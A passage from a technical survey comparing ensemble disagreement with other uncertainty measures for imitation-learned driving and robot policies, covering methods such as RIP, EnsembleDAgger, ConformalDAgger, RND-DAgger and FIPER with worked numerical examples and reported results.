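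RIP failed in about 60% of the roundabout drives. The ensemble can reject plans that some models rate as unlikely, but this does not give it a skill that none of the models has learned. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) later reached success rates of 80% on roundabouts, 100% on hills and 76% in the busy town without an ensemble. Its planner predicts a goal in coordinates that follow the road, then computes a path that a simple physical model of the car can drive. RIP's worst-case rule still did better on abnormal turns, at 87% against 83%. The later method also received a sequence of waypoints along the route, so the two had unequal inputs, but knowledge of the road's shape seems to have helped more than caution did.

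### Warning of a crash, and asking for help

Filos and colleagues tested whether disagreement could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the method's uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement between RIP's models was a useful signal, but DIM's uncertainty measure was not. DIM has only one model, so it had to use the negative log-likelihood of its plan, which can be high simply because the expert's behaviour varies.

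The adaptive version, AdaRIP, measures how much the models disagree about the plan it has chosen. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the system queries the expert, follows the expert's plan instead, stores it, and updates the models. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on validation data to give a chosen rate of missed warnings. On the tasks where RIP had done worst, AdaRIP's success rate rose as it received more demonstrations from the CARLA autopilot, which acted as the expert. In some of these scenes, RIP had detected a problem but could not find a safe plan, and the expert provided one. However, AdaRIP can need many demonstrations, and learning from new ones can make it lose old skills.

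The worst-case rule may also hide the disagreement that AdaRIP uses to decide when to query the expert. In the roundabout example, the worst-case rule selects plan B, which has zero variance, so the system would not query the expert even though every model gives the plan a low likelihood. The average rule selects plan A, whose variance of 18 could trigger a query. A second threshold on the likelihood itself would catch plan B, but DIM's results suggest that likelihood would often be a misleading signal.

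### What caution costs

RIP always returns the plan with the highest score, however low that score is. A system that refused any plan scoring below −4.5 would accept plan A under the average rule but reject both plans under the worst-case rule. Adding models makes refusals more frequent, because another model can lower a plan's worst score but never raise it. Refusing is not automatically safe, because stopping is also a plan, and the expert might never choose to stop in a roundabout. Taking the minimum score over models can also support a formal guarantee, which a later section covers.

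The worst-case rule can also let the worst-trained model determine the choice. Suppose two well-trained models score plan A at −1 and plan B at −9, while a poorly trained third model scores them at −12.0 and −11.9. The worst-case rule chooses B because the third model scores it 0.1 higher than A. The average rule chooses A, which averages −4.7 to B's −10.0.

Filos and colleagues note that an ensemble may contain "a pessimistic but trivial model" and suggest conditional value at risk, which averages the worst part of the distribution instead of using only the lowest score. In this example, averaging the two lowest scores gives −6.5 for A and −10.5 for B, so A still scores higher.

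A model can set the worst-case score even when it predicts the same path as the others. If its bell curves are four times as wide as the others', its log-likelihood on that path is lower by log 4, or about 1.4, for each coordinate of each position. Over 20 positions with two coordinates each, the difference is about 55. That model then sets the worst-case score of every plan close to the path, and the variance across the models' scores is high even though they agree about where to go. RIP's measure therefore mixes disagreement about the route with disagreement about how variable the expert is.

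### The same planner on 600,000 recorded scenes

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, tested RIP ensembles on a much larger set of real recordings. They trained the models on recordings from dry days in Moscow to predict where other vehicles would go in the next five seconds. The final test included Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, with rain and snow. In the shifted scenes, the average position error was 1.30 metres for five cloned models and 1.41 metres for one.

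Penalising disagreement among the models barely changed the error. With five cloned models, ranking trajectories by their mean log-likelihood across the models gave an error of 1.299 metres in the shifted scenes, and subtracting the standard deviation from that mean gave 1.303 metres.

The uncertainty scores did not identify the unfamiliar cities either. A random shifted scene had a higher score than a random familiar one 52% of the time without the disagreement term and 51% with it, where 50% is chance. Malinin and colleagues suggest that traffic may be so unpredictable everywhere that it masks the shift. The scores were still good at finding large errors, and a single model provided most of this benefit. When the program replaced predictions with the truth, starting with the most uncertain, the area under the curve of remaining error was 12.9 for one model and 10.6 for five, compared with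 about 33 for a random order.

### Ensembles in recent driving planners

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent test, which concerns collisions. Xiong and colleagues took two planners that turn camera images into a driving path, UniAD and VAD, and retrained parts of each five times. They then tested which signals could identify plans that came within a metre of another road user in the nuScenes recordings. The table shows how often, in per cent, each signal ranked a random colliding plan above a random safe one.

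| Signal | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the five plans' endpoints | 59.9 | 62.7 |
| One planner's plan checked against its own traffic predictions | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| The same check, with a vote among five planners | 81.5 | 70.0 |
| A separate network trained to predict collisions | 90.3 | 90.7 |

The spread did little better than chance because it measures uncertainty about the car's path, while a collision also depends on where other road users are. Five plans with different speeds on an empty road have a large spread and no collision. If all five plans hit a bus that no version of the planner detected, the spread may be zero. The second case was likely in this experiment because all five versions of each planner shared the same frozen perception network. Across the four planners that Xiong and colleagues studied, 11% to 21% of the colliding plans involved an object the planner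 had missed.

Five fully independent planners might therefore do better. The recordings are also mostly of ordinary city driving, so the test shows that disagreement is a poor general predictor of collisions, but not that it fails in the unfamiliar places RIP was designed for.

When Xiong and colleagues connected the trained network to the brakes in simulated emergencies, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. Even this monitor is far from ready for use on real roads, because on the nuScenes recordings it missed about half of the collision episodes at a threshold that allowed one false alarm every two minutes.

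Another reason to avoid a full ensemble is that it requires several trained models and takes more resources to deploy, a criticism made in *Mimir* (2025), which presents a planner that estimates uncertainty in its goals. *SUPER-AD* (2025) instead samples from the output of one network that labels the road scene. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) draws 128 candidate plans from a diffusion model, which generates plans by gradually removing noise. A simple safety rule based on these candidates raised the driving score by 1.7% on a CARLA benchmark. But samples from one model mainly show the range of behaviour it has learned, and they can all share its mistakes.

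Ensembles are still competitive where accuracy matters more than saving computation. The winning entry in the NAVSIM v2 driving challenge, described in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025), combines six models that score candidate trajectories.

A common compromise is to give one network several output heads. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures disagreement between heads that predict future reward from a shared encoder. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found, for a model of robot motion, that this sharing can make the ensemble overconfident. Training the members separately roughly halved the overconfidence, but 100 steps ahead their errors were still about five times as large as their disagreement implied. Only 15% of the true outcomes fell inside an interval that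 should have contained 68%. As noted earlier, errors in the scale of the disagreement matter less when only its ranking is used.

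## Calling the expert when the ensemble disagrees: EnsembleDAgger and its successors

AdaRIP queries the expert when its models disagree about a plan. This use of disagreement grew out of attempts to make DAgger safer. In DAgger, the expert labels the states that the imitator reaches and often shares control. At each step, the system executes the expert's action with a probability that shrinks by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.5, the expert controls half the steps in the first round and an eighth in the third.

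This random choice does not depend on the state of the car, so it can leave a half-trained imitator in control at the edge of a ditch. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) replaced the random choice with two tests.

### Two tests for keeping control

The imitator is an ensemble that acts on the average of its members' actions. It keeps control for a step only if

variance of the members' actions ≤ χ, and ‖average action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ

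Otherwise the expert acts. Menda and colleagues call these the doubt rule and the discrepancy rule. The discrepancy rule alone is an idealised form of SafeDAgger, an earlier method.

Each rule catches errors that the other misses. Suppose a vehicle is half a metre off course and the five ensemble members propose steering values of −0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. Their average is 0.1 and their variance is 0.37. If the expert would steer at 0.15, the squared discrepancy is only 0.0025, but the average is close to the expert's value by coincidence. Only the doubt rule hands control to the expert. At a junction where all five members steer at −0.5 and the expert would steer at 0.5, the variance is zero and the squared discrepancy is 1, so only the discrepancy rule hands over control.

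The combined rule does not reduce the number of expert labels needed. If the doubt rule fails, the expert drives, and if it holds, the program still needs the expert's action to check the discrepancy rule. EnsembleDAgger was designed to make data collection safer. To query the expert less often, a system has to drop the discrepancy rule or predict its outcome, and it can then miss errors that all the ensemble members share.

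The doubt rule also treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. That is reasonable if the expert keeps a margin from danger, but it fails on a narrow bridge that the expert crosses every day, because the ensemble members agree there even though a small error is dangerous. Menda and colleagues list such bottlenecks as an open problem.

### A pendulum and a running robot

Menda and colleagues first tested the rules on a simulated pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed. The expert was a control law with limited torque, so it could not stabilise the pendulum from every state. They chose χ and τ so that each rule let a ten-member imitator act in an equally large part of the state space. The doubt rule let the imitator act around the labelled states, while the discrepancy rule let it act in scattered places where it happened to agree with the expert, some of them dangerous.

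They then set the thresholds in advance and repeated a six-round training run 30 times. With χ = 0.001, the doubt rule had no failures, meaning the pendulum never reached a state from which the expert couldn't stabilise it. The discrepancy rule had failures at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. The stricter threshold, 0.05, led to fewer failures but slower learning.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they compared five values of each threshold and repeated each setting 100 times. For any given loss of score during data collection, the doubt rule produced a better imitator than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules always gave a higher score during collection than using either alone, but it trained a slightly better imitator than the doubt rule at only one of the five paired settings. The discrepancy rule therefore mainly added safety, which here means only that the score stayed high, because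 the experiment did not explicitly define failure.

### Labelling only the states in dispute

Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023), in *DADAgger*, used disagreement to reduce the number of expert labels. Their imitator drives a whole episode alone. The program then ranks the visited states by the variance across dropout masks and asks the expert to label only a fixed share, those with the highest variance.

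In the CarRacing game, labelling 20% of the states, chosen by ensemble disagreement, was enough for a successful lap in all five runs, while labelling a random 20% was enough in two. At 40%, random selection also succeeded every time, probably because successive frames are so similar. On HalfCheetah, labelling 10% of the states matched full DAgger, though neither matched the expert.

The method can also build a dataset from scratch. After 50 rounds it had collected 746 labels, fewer than the 1,139 in the demonstration set used for the other racing tests, and a policy trained once on those labels could complete the lap. But 30 of the 50 rounds failed in similar ways. Haridas and colleagues suspect a cycle in which the networks agree on a wrong action, the program therefore doesn't request a label, and retraining doesn't correct the error.

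Ranking also avoids an absolute threshold, but the program then requests the same share of labels for a competent imitator as for a poor one.

### Thresholds that are too low or too high

Menda and colleagues gave no method for choosing χ and τ, and later experiments show that results depend heavily on these thresholds. In *CubeDAgger*, Kobayashi (2025) ran EnsembleDAgger on three simulated robots with discrepancy thresholds of 1 and 0.1. At 1, the imitator's errors caused large drops in score during training. At 0.1, the expert kept control almost all the time, and the trained policy handled disturbances less well because its data contained few recoveries.

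Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, varied EnsembleDAgger's disagreement threshold in a simulated task where a robot carries a cup to a goal and the expert switches to a different goal after several episodes. With a threshold of 0.03, the robot asked for help 70–80% of the time in the first episode, before anything had changed. With 0.09, it failed to detect the change and continued to predict the old actions. Even at 0.06, the value they chose for the main comparison, the expert's share of the steps rose only to about 30% after the switch, and the simulated expert was already intervening at random on about 20% of steps.

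Disagreement can detect missing data but not outdated data, so no threshold could have made it a reliable detector of this change. The robot was in familiar states, where every member of the ensemble had learned the old goal, so their outputs could be expected to agree.

### Calibrating uncertainty from the expert's corrections

Zhao and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty from the imitator's recent errors, using a method called conformal prediction. Their algorithm, ConformalDAgger, needs no ensemble. It puts an interval of half-width q around each predicted action and checks whether the expert's action falls inside whenever it receives one. The update is

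q ← q + (γ/p)(miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if not, α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving the expert's action at that step. Without feedback, q stays the same. Dividing by p makes each correction larger when feedback is rare. The robot asks for help when the interval is wider than a threshold.

Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.004, p = 0.2 and q starts at 0.01. A miss raises q by 0.018 and a hit lowers it by 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss and q settles where about 10% of predictions miss. If the expert changes goal and the next three predictions miss, q rises to 0.064. A robot that asks whenever q is above 0.06 now asks at every step. With p now 1, each hit lowers q by only 0.0004, so the robot needs ten hits before it stops asking.

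The guarantee concerns the long-run miss rate. With a constant γ and p, and errors no larger than B, the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(B + γ/p)/(γT)

however the expert or the environment changes. Zhao and colleagues state this for every run, but it can only hold on average over the random timing of feedback. If no feedback happens to arrive, q never moves and every prediction can miss. The bound is also loose for short tasks. With B = 0.1 and the other values above, it is 30/T, which allows an average miss rate of up to 25% over 200 steps. ConformalDAgger resets q at the start of each episode, so it never benefits from a longer run. And the guarantee covers only whether the interval contains the expert's action, which doesn't make the robot's own action safe.

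In the cup task, the expert's share of the steps rose from about 20% to 60% as soon as the goal changed. The miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. When Zhao and colleagues instead changed the robot's starting position, the kind of covariate shift that disagreement is meant to detect, the two methods performed about equally well.

ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger were also compared on a real robot arm that had learned to wipe a whiteboard in a straight line. When the expert switched to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger requested more help and learned a clearer zigzag. This is weak evidence against ensembles, because the "ensemble" was three action samples from a single policy.

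ConformalDAgger still needs a threshold, but the choice matters less. In the cup task, it adapted well with values from 0.03 to 0.15, although the lowest still caused constant requests. The method also depends on unsolicited feedback, because a robot that gets no feedback from the expert cannot detect its mistakes.

### Disagreement as a trigger in recent robots

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use EnsembleDAgger as a baseline. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows both a missed call to the expert and an unnecessary one in a driving simulator. Disagreement stayed below its threshold when the car ahead turned suddenly, and exceeded it on a curve that the imitator could handle.

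Their method, AIM, trains a network to predict when the imitator's action will differ from the expert's, including several steps ahead. The comparison below includes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when the ensemble disagrees or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low (see the survey *Physical AI*, 2026). Each method could use up to 2,000 expert steps. All figures are percentages, and "expert share" is the share of training steps that the expert controlled.

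| Method | Driving: expert share | Driving: success | Grid maze: expert share | Grid maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 55 | 60 | 36 | 38 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 21 | 58 | 27 | 42 |
| AIM | 24 | 82 | 9 | 63 |
| Expert | – | 84 | – | 78 |

Without look-ahead training, AIM's driving success fell to 57%, slightly below EnsembleDAgger's. Much of AIM's advantage therefore seems to come from requesting help before a mistake, which a method based on disagreement about the current action cannot do. The expert was a trained network, so these results don't show how people would cope with the requests.

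Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, did use human experts, with a real robot arm that puts a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. EnsembleDAgger needed the human for 16% of the steps with the cup and 26% with the block. When the human watched and decided when to take over, the figures were 10% and 6%. The robot had learned both destinations, and Yuan and colleagues point out that actions can vary a lot even when all of them lead to a good result. The extra human steps reflect the same kind of false alarm as in the example of the tree in the road.

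Their own method predicts the outcomes of ten candidate actions and has a vision-language model compare the predicted outcomes with the instruction. The method asks a question if the instruction is ambiguous and requests a takeover only if no candidate would work. Its intervention rates were 6% and 5%, but each question counted as a single step.

Suddenly switching control between the imitator and the expert can itself cause trouble. Kobayashi trained a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the imitator held control early in the episodes and made mistakes. The human exaggerated the commands to exceed the discrepancy threshold, and the sudden switch drove the robot into walls. CubeDAgger blends the actions of the expert and the ensemble members instead of switching between them. It also trains the members so that their errors on the recorded data stay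 within the disagreement threshold, which makes the threshold easier to interpret. After 30 minutes of interaction, its policies scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. Those trained with EnsembleDAgger never did, but Kobayashi stopped after one EnsembleDAgger training run because it was too tiring for the human.

For large robot policies that follow written instructions, disagreement can also determine which demonstrations to request before the robot acts. These policies turn random noise into an action in small steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures disagreement by starting two policies from the same noise and comparing the directions in which they would change it. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that selecting demonstrations this way required at least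 22% fewer of them than the alternatives tested. Other methods, including RND-DAgger and the method of Keller and colleagues, replace the ensemble with a different measure of unfamiliarity. The next section compares such measures.

### Repairing the policy without an expert

A robot running unattended may have no expert to call when a sensor fails. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) use the ensemble's consensus in place of the expert's label. Each member is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of past observations. Each receives data from a different random subset of the sensors, so a broken sensor misleads only the members that use it.

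At every step, each member predicts an action and its variance. The program combines the predictions one at a time, giving more weight to those with low variance. It then trains every member towards the combined action, giving more weight to the updates of members whose variance was high. It uses an approximate gradient so that it can make this update after each step without replaying the episode.

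Suppose member A does not take the broken sensor as input and outputs a steering value of 0.1 with a variance of 0.01. Member B does take it as input and outputs 0.9 with a variance of 0.09. The weight on B is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so the consensus is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. The training weights are 0.59 for A and 0.97 for B, so B receives the stronger correction.

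This works only if members with wrong predictions also output a high variance. If B's variance were 0.001 instead, the consensus would be 0.83, and the program would train the accurate member towards the error. The weights don't depend directly on the spread between members, although each member's distance from the consensus determines what it learns.

Lemmel and colleagues pretrained ensembles on 50 expert trajectories and then tested three faults in simulation:

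- **A shifted sensor.** Adding 0.1 to one joint reading of a four-legged robot, Ant, left it unable to walk. Over 100 episodes of self-training, ensembles whose members saw each sensor with a probability of 50% or 70% recovered to near their original performance. An ensemble whose members saw everything did not recover, and neither did any ensemble without self-training.
- **A dead sensor.** With another joint reading fixed at zero, the 50% ensemble recovered partly. Five members worked best.
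- **Growing noise.** HalfCheetah ran without resets while noise on two sensors rose to a standard deviation of 0.1. Ten members with self-training ran further before collapsing than the same ten without it.

The shifted-sensor test used three random seeds per ensemble. Recovery took many episodes even with updates at every step, and a real robot that cannot walk may not get 100 attempts. The method also needs some members that don't use the faulty sensor. With five members, the chance that all of them use a given sensor is about 3% at 50% visibility but 17% at 70%. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested different faults in several sensors at once, which could leave fewer members unaffected.

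The same program can also learn from an expert when one is available, using EnsembleDAgger's two tests to decide when to hand control to the expert. With one type of recurrent network, it scored 6,243 on Ant, 5,180 on HalfCheetah and 8,674 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 6,318, 5,072 and 8,683 for EnsembleDAgger with the same type of network. Updating at every step therefore barely affected performance.

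### Penalty or query

DRIL's ensemble stays fixed throughout training, so the disagreement penalty for taking a side road missing from the demonstrations is as large at the end as at the start, and the imitator learns to avoid the road even if the expert would take it. Haridas and colleagues make this criticism, arguing that DRIL may not be able to learn from incomplete data. Querying the expert instead adds the missing labels. After about ten labels, the ensemble members largely agree, as in the toy calculation in the first section, and few further queries are needed.

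DRIL's disagreement penalty requires more practice by the imitator instead of more expert time. Its Atari runs lasted up to 20 million steps but needed no labels beyond the original demonstrations, while DADAgger built its racing dataset from 746 labels in 50 rounds. Labels can be hard to provide, because people are slow to take over and struggle to specify several joint commands at once. Labelling after the episode, as DADAgger does, removes the time pressure but leaves the imitator in control when it is most likely to fail.

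A false alarm usually does less harm when it triggers a query than when it triggers a penalty. If the ensemble members disagree about which side of a tree to pass, a penalty discourages the imitator from taking a road that the expert uses, while a query wastes a few seconds of the expert's time. If each member commits to one side, the unnecessary queries continue, because further labels will not make the members agree.

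Neither method detects an error that all the ensemble members share. But a system with an expert on call can also check a random sample of states or let the expert interrupt, and either could break the cycle that Haridas and colleagues suspected. An imitator trained with a penalty has no comparable way to correct such errors.

DAgger's bound is tighter than DRIL's, but it assumes that the expert labels every state the imitator reaches, so it does not apply to a system that queries the expert only when its ensemble disagrees. Guarantees for selective queries come from Bayesian imitation, which a later section covers.

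## Disagreement compared with other measures of distance from the data

Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the ensemble members happen to extrapolate differently. Other methods measure distance from the training data more directly, and several need only one trained policy. If they work as well, a designer has little reason to train an ensemble. Few experiments compare the two approaches under otherwise equal conditions.

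### Copying a random network

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, start with a network f whose weights are random and never change. They train a second network, f̂, to reproduce f's outputs on the expert's state-action pairs. The outputs mean nothing in themselves, but f̂ learns to match them only where it has examples, so its error on a new pair indicates how unfamiliar that pair is. Their method, RED, turns the error into a reward:

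r(s, a) = exp(−σ‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖²)

The parameter σ is chosen so that most demonstrated pairs have a reward close to 1. With σ = 5, a squared error of 0.01 in the middle of the lane gives a reward of 0.95, while a squared error of 0.6 at half a metre off course gives 0.05. Reinforcement learning then trains the imitator on this fixed reward.

RED handles an expert who sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right well. Both actions appear in the demonstrations, so both have a high reward, whereas cloned policies would disagree if some committed to the left and others to the right. RED has difficulty with an expert so variable that every action occurs in every state, because with unlimited data the reward would be the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues reply that with that much data, cloning would be enough.

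RED was tested on five MuJoCo robots with four demonstrations each. On four of them, it did about as well as GAIL, the adversarial method, or better, and its scores were much more consistent. On Walker2d, RED scored 4,481 with a standard deviation of 21, while GAIL scored 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. On HalfCheetah, RED was clearly worse, scoring 3,072 against GAIL's 4,516.

In a driving simulator with obstacles and a single human demonstration, RED covered an average distance of 4,825 before a collision, out of a possible 7,485, compared with 1,033 for cloning and 795 for GAIL. Unlike GAIL, RED had an added penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstrations, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the reward formula alone.

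The exponential makes the reward nearly flat far from the data. With σ = 5, reducing the squared error from 3 to 2 raises the reward from 0.0000003 to 0.00005, an increase too small to guide learning. This may be why RED needed a cloned policy as its starting point on HalfCheetah and Ant. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) also warns that RED can perform poorly when the initial policy is far from the expert, and *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that RED performs worse when expert data are sparse.

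Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared RED with DRIL's disagreement reward in their PyBullet experiments, giving both the same tuning budget. Their version of DRIL used dropout and left out the cloning updates. The table shows mean scores over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Robot | RED | DRIL's reward | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 403 (164) | 414 (109) | 629 (19) |
| HalfCheetah | −1,374 (89) | −1,416 (48) | 509 (186) |
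| Hopper | 641 (158) | 762 (96) | 1,006 (12) |
| Walker2D | 548 (124) | 591 (88) | 220 (24) |

The disagreement reward and the random-network reward gave practically indistinguishable results, and both did worse than cloning on the same three robots. On these tasks, the choice between them mattered much less than whether the reward was useful.

### Deciding when to query the expert

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) uses the same error to decide when the expert should take over. Its method, RND-DAgger, trains f̂ on states alone, so variation in the expert's actions cannot trigger a query. The expert takes control when the error exceeds a threshold, set in all three tasks to twice the average error on the training data. The imitator regains control only after the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number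 of consecutive steps, called the minimal expert time.

The tasks were a racing game, HalfCheetah and a 3D maze. Programs stood in for the human expert, and Biré and colleagues converted the number of steps that needed an expert action into minutes. They also tested EnsembleDAgger with the minimal expert time added.

| Method | Race: success | Race: expert minutes | HalfCheetah: score | HalfCheetah: expert minutes | Maze: success | Maze: expert minutes |
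|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND-DAgger | 94% | 27.8 | 2,490 | 6.6 | 72% | 27.0 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 95% | 52.3 | 2,489 | 11.8 | 63% | 85.7 |
| EnsembleDAgger with minimal expert time | 94% | 30.4 | 2,502 | 7.4 | 71% | 80.2 |

The saving in expert time is large, but EnsembleDAgger needs the extra time because its discrepancy rule requires the expert's action at every step, not because it uses disagreement. A trigger based on disagreement alone would avoid this, but Biré and colleagues did not test one.

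The minimal expert time also explains much of the difference in performance. Adding it to EnsembleDAgger almost eliminated the difference in the maze. On HalfCheetah, RND-DAgger without it handed control to the expert 1,985 times, compared with 1,452 for EnsembleDAgger. When both methods used it, RND-DAgger did so 708 times and EnsembleDAgger 315 times. These results give no clear reason to prefer the random network's error to disagreement as a measure of unfamiliarity.

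RND-DAgger, tested with a human expert in the racing game, matched a method in which the human watches throughout and decides when to step in. RND-DAgger took less of the human's time because the game could run at high speed until an alarm went off.

### Removing noise from an action

Another approach is to test whether a model trained on the data can restore a corrupted action. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, an offline reinforcement learning method that does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise. DOSER adds noise to an action, has the network estimate the original in one step, and uses the distance between the estimate and the original as the measure of unfamiliarity.

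Suppose the expert always steers at about 0.1 in a certain bend and the policy proposes 0.6. The network was trained only on actions near 0.1 there, so when noise is added to 0.6, it restores the action to about 0.12, an error of 0.48. In front of the tree, where the expert steers at −0.5 or 0.5, the network can restore either of these but moves an action of 0 towards one side. This works only if the noise is moderate. Under heavy noise, the best one-step estimate is the average of left and right, which is 0, so steering into the tree would have the lowest error. DOSER draws its noise levels at random from a wide range.

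A toy example compares four detectors. An agent on a line between −10 and 10 takes steps of up to 1 towards a target at 0. One dataset contains the best steps with small random changes of up to 0.05, the other with changes of up to 0.5. The results, shown as heat maps without detection rates, were as follows:

- **Five dynamics models.** Disagreement about the next position was often low for actions outside the data, so the ensemble missed many of them.
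- **Dropout.** Variance across 20 dropout masks in a value network was also unreliable.
- **A variational autoencoder.** This network compresses each action into a few random numbers and then reconstructs it. Its reconstruction error separated familiar from unfamiliar actions better than the first two, but not reliably.
- **The diffusion model.** Its error separated them across the whole range of positions and actions.

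The paper's explanation is that the ensemble confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, but a simpler one is possible. If the next position is the old position plus the step, all five networks can learn the addition and predict correctly even for steps that are not in the data. Their agreement would then fail to flag unfamiliar actions, but it would correctly indicate that the model is reliable for them. As earlier sections described, disagreement between dynamics models tracks model error more closely than it tracks distance from the data. An ensemble of cloned policies would have been a fairer comparison with the diffusion model, which also learns which actions the data contain.

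Detection rates on simulated robots are available only for the diffusion detector. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 0.9% of familiar actions, it caught 58% of actions altered by noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 97% when the standard deviation was 1. Small departures from the data, which an imitator makes first, are therefore harder to detect than large ones.

### Disagreement on different scales

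A disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and negligible in another. DRIL and RND-DAgger avoid this problem by setting their thresholds from values measured on the training data. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, another method for offline reinforcement learning, rescales the disagreement itself:

u(s) = disagreement(s) / q

UNIQ measures disagreement as the standard deviation of several value networks' predictions of future reward, then divides it by q, a high quantile of the networks' prediction errors on held-out data. If q is 0.25, a disagreement of 0.5 becomes 2, and UNIQ makes its value estimates more cautious in that state. If q is 5, the same disagreement becomes 0.1, and UNIQ allows more optimism. All states in a task share the same q, so the rescaling doesn't change their ranking and gives no guarantee for any single state.

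UNIQ averaged 85.2 across nine simulated robot tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on. Removing the rescaling reduced its score on one Hopper dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, but that test used a single random seed. The 59.3 is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where UNIQ averaged 101.6 on the same dataset over three seeds, including this one. The other two seeds would have had to average about 123, more than any method scored on any of the nine tasks.

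UNIQ also subtracts κ times the *unscaled* disagreement from its value estimates, and κ still had to differ between tasks. Setting κ = 1 for every task gave scores of 13.7 on the Hopper dataset and 77.4 on a Walker2d dataset. Removing the term (κ = 0) raised these scores to 58.1 and 82.5.

### Policies that generate varied actions

Many recent robot policies are generative. Diffusion policies and most vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, turn random noise into an action. The same policy can therefore pass a tree on the left in one run and on the right in the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that such policies behave more randomly at run time than earlier ones, and that existing measures of epistemic uncertainty require a lot of computation or may not suit them.

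Suppose five generative policies have all learned the expert's behaviour perfectly, and each produces one action. If three steer at −0.5 and two at 0.5, the variance is 0.24, even though all five have learned the same distribution of actions. Starting every policy from the same noise, as a method in the previous section does, removes this problem in principle, because well-trained policies of this kind should turn the same noise into the same action.

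Averaging the outputs can also be dangerous. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) trains several diffusion policies, controls the robot with their mean action, and uses the covariance to detect unfamiliar situations. This is reasonable if there is only one good way to place a stitch, but in the tree example, the mean of the five actions above is −0.1, which hits the trunk.

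*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy instead of variance. Entropy is low when the sampled actions fall into a few tight groups. For example, if the steering range is divided into bins 0.1 wide, a confident policy might put half its samples in one bin near −0.5 and half in another near 0.5, giving a variance of 0.25 and an entropy of log 2, or 0.7. A confused policy might spread its samples evenly over the ten bins between −0.5 and 0.5, giving a variance of only 0.08 but an entropy of log 10, or 2.3. Ranking the two by variance would therefore wrongly place the confident policy as the more uncertain one.

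Their system, FIPER, combines this entropy with the error of a network trained to copy a random network's outputs on the policy's internal representation of the camera image. It sums each signal over a short window and predicts a failure only if both exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, using 10 to 50 successful runs to set the thresholds.

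FIPER predicted 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum episode length, but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. If one of its two signals had been enough to raise an alarm, it would have caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. The average of FIPER's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes was 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. None of the four was an ensemble, although *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes ensembles as the long-standing de facto approach to this kind of detection.

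### Matching an ensemble at lower cost

Keller and colleagues did include an ensemble, of two vision-language-action policies. Their alternative compares the internal representation of a new observation, z, with those of the N training observations, and computes

u(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(z)

where k(z) lists the similarity of z to each training observation, K contains the similarities among the training observations, and λ is a small constant. Similarity falls from 1 for identical representations towards 0 for distant ones. With a single training observation and a negligible λ, a similarity of 0.5 gives u = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The score needs no second policy and no further training, because the formula uses only representations that the policy already computes.

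On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, this score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as the ensemble did. When a stronger policy took over in the situations with the highest scores, the success rate rose at least as much as with the ensemble. Scoring was up to about 50 times faster than with the ensemble, and preparing the detector for each round of training was up to 44 times faster. The ensemble had only two members, the smallest possible number, so a larger one might have done better, but it would have been slower still.

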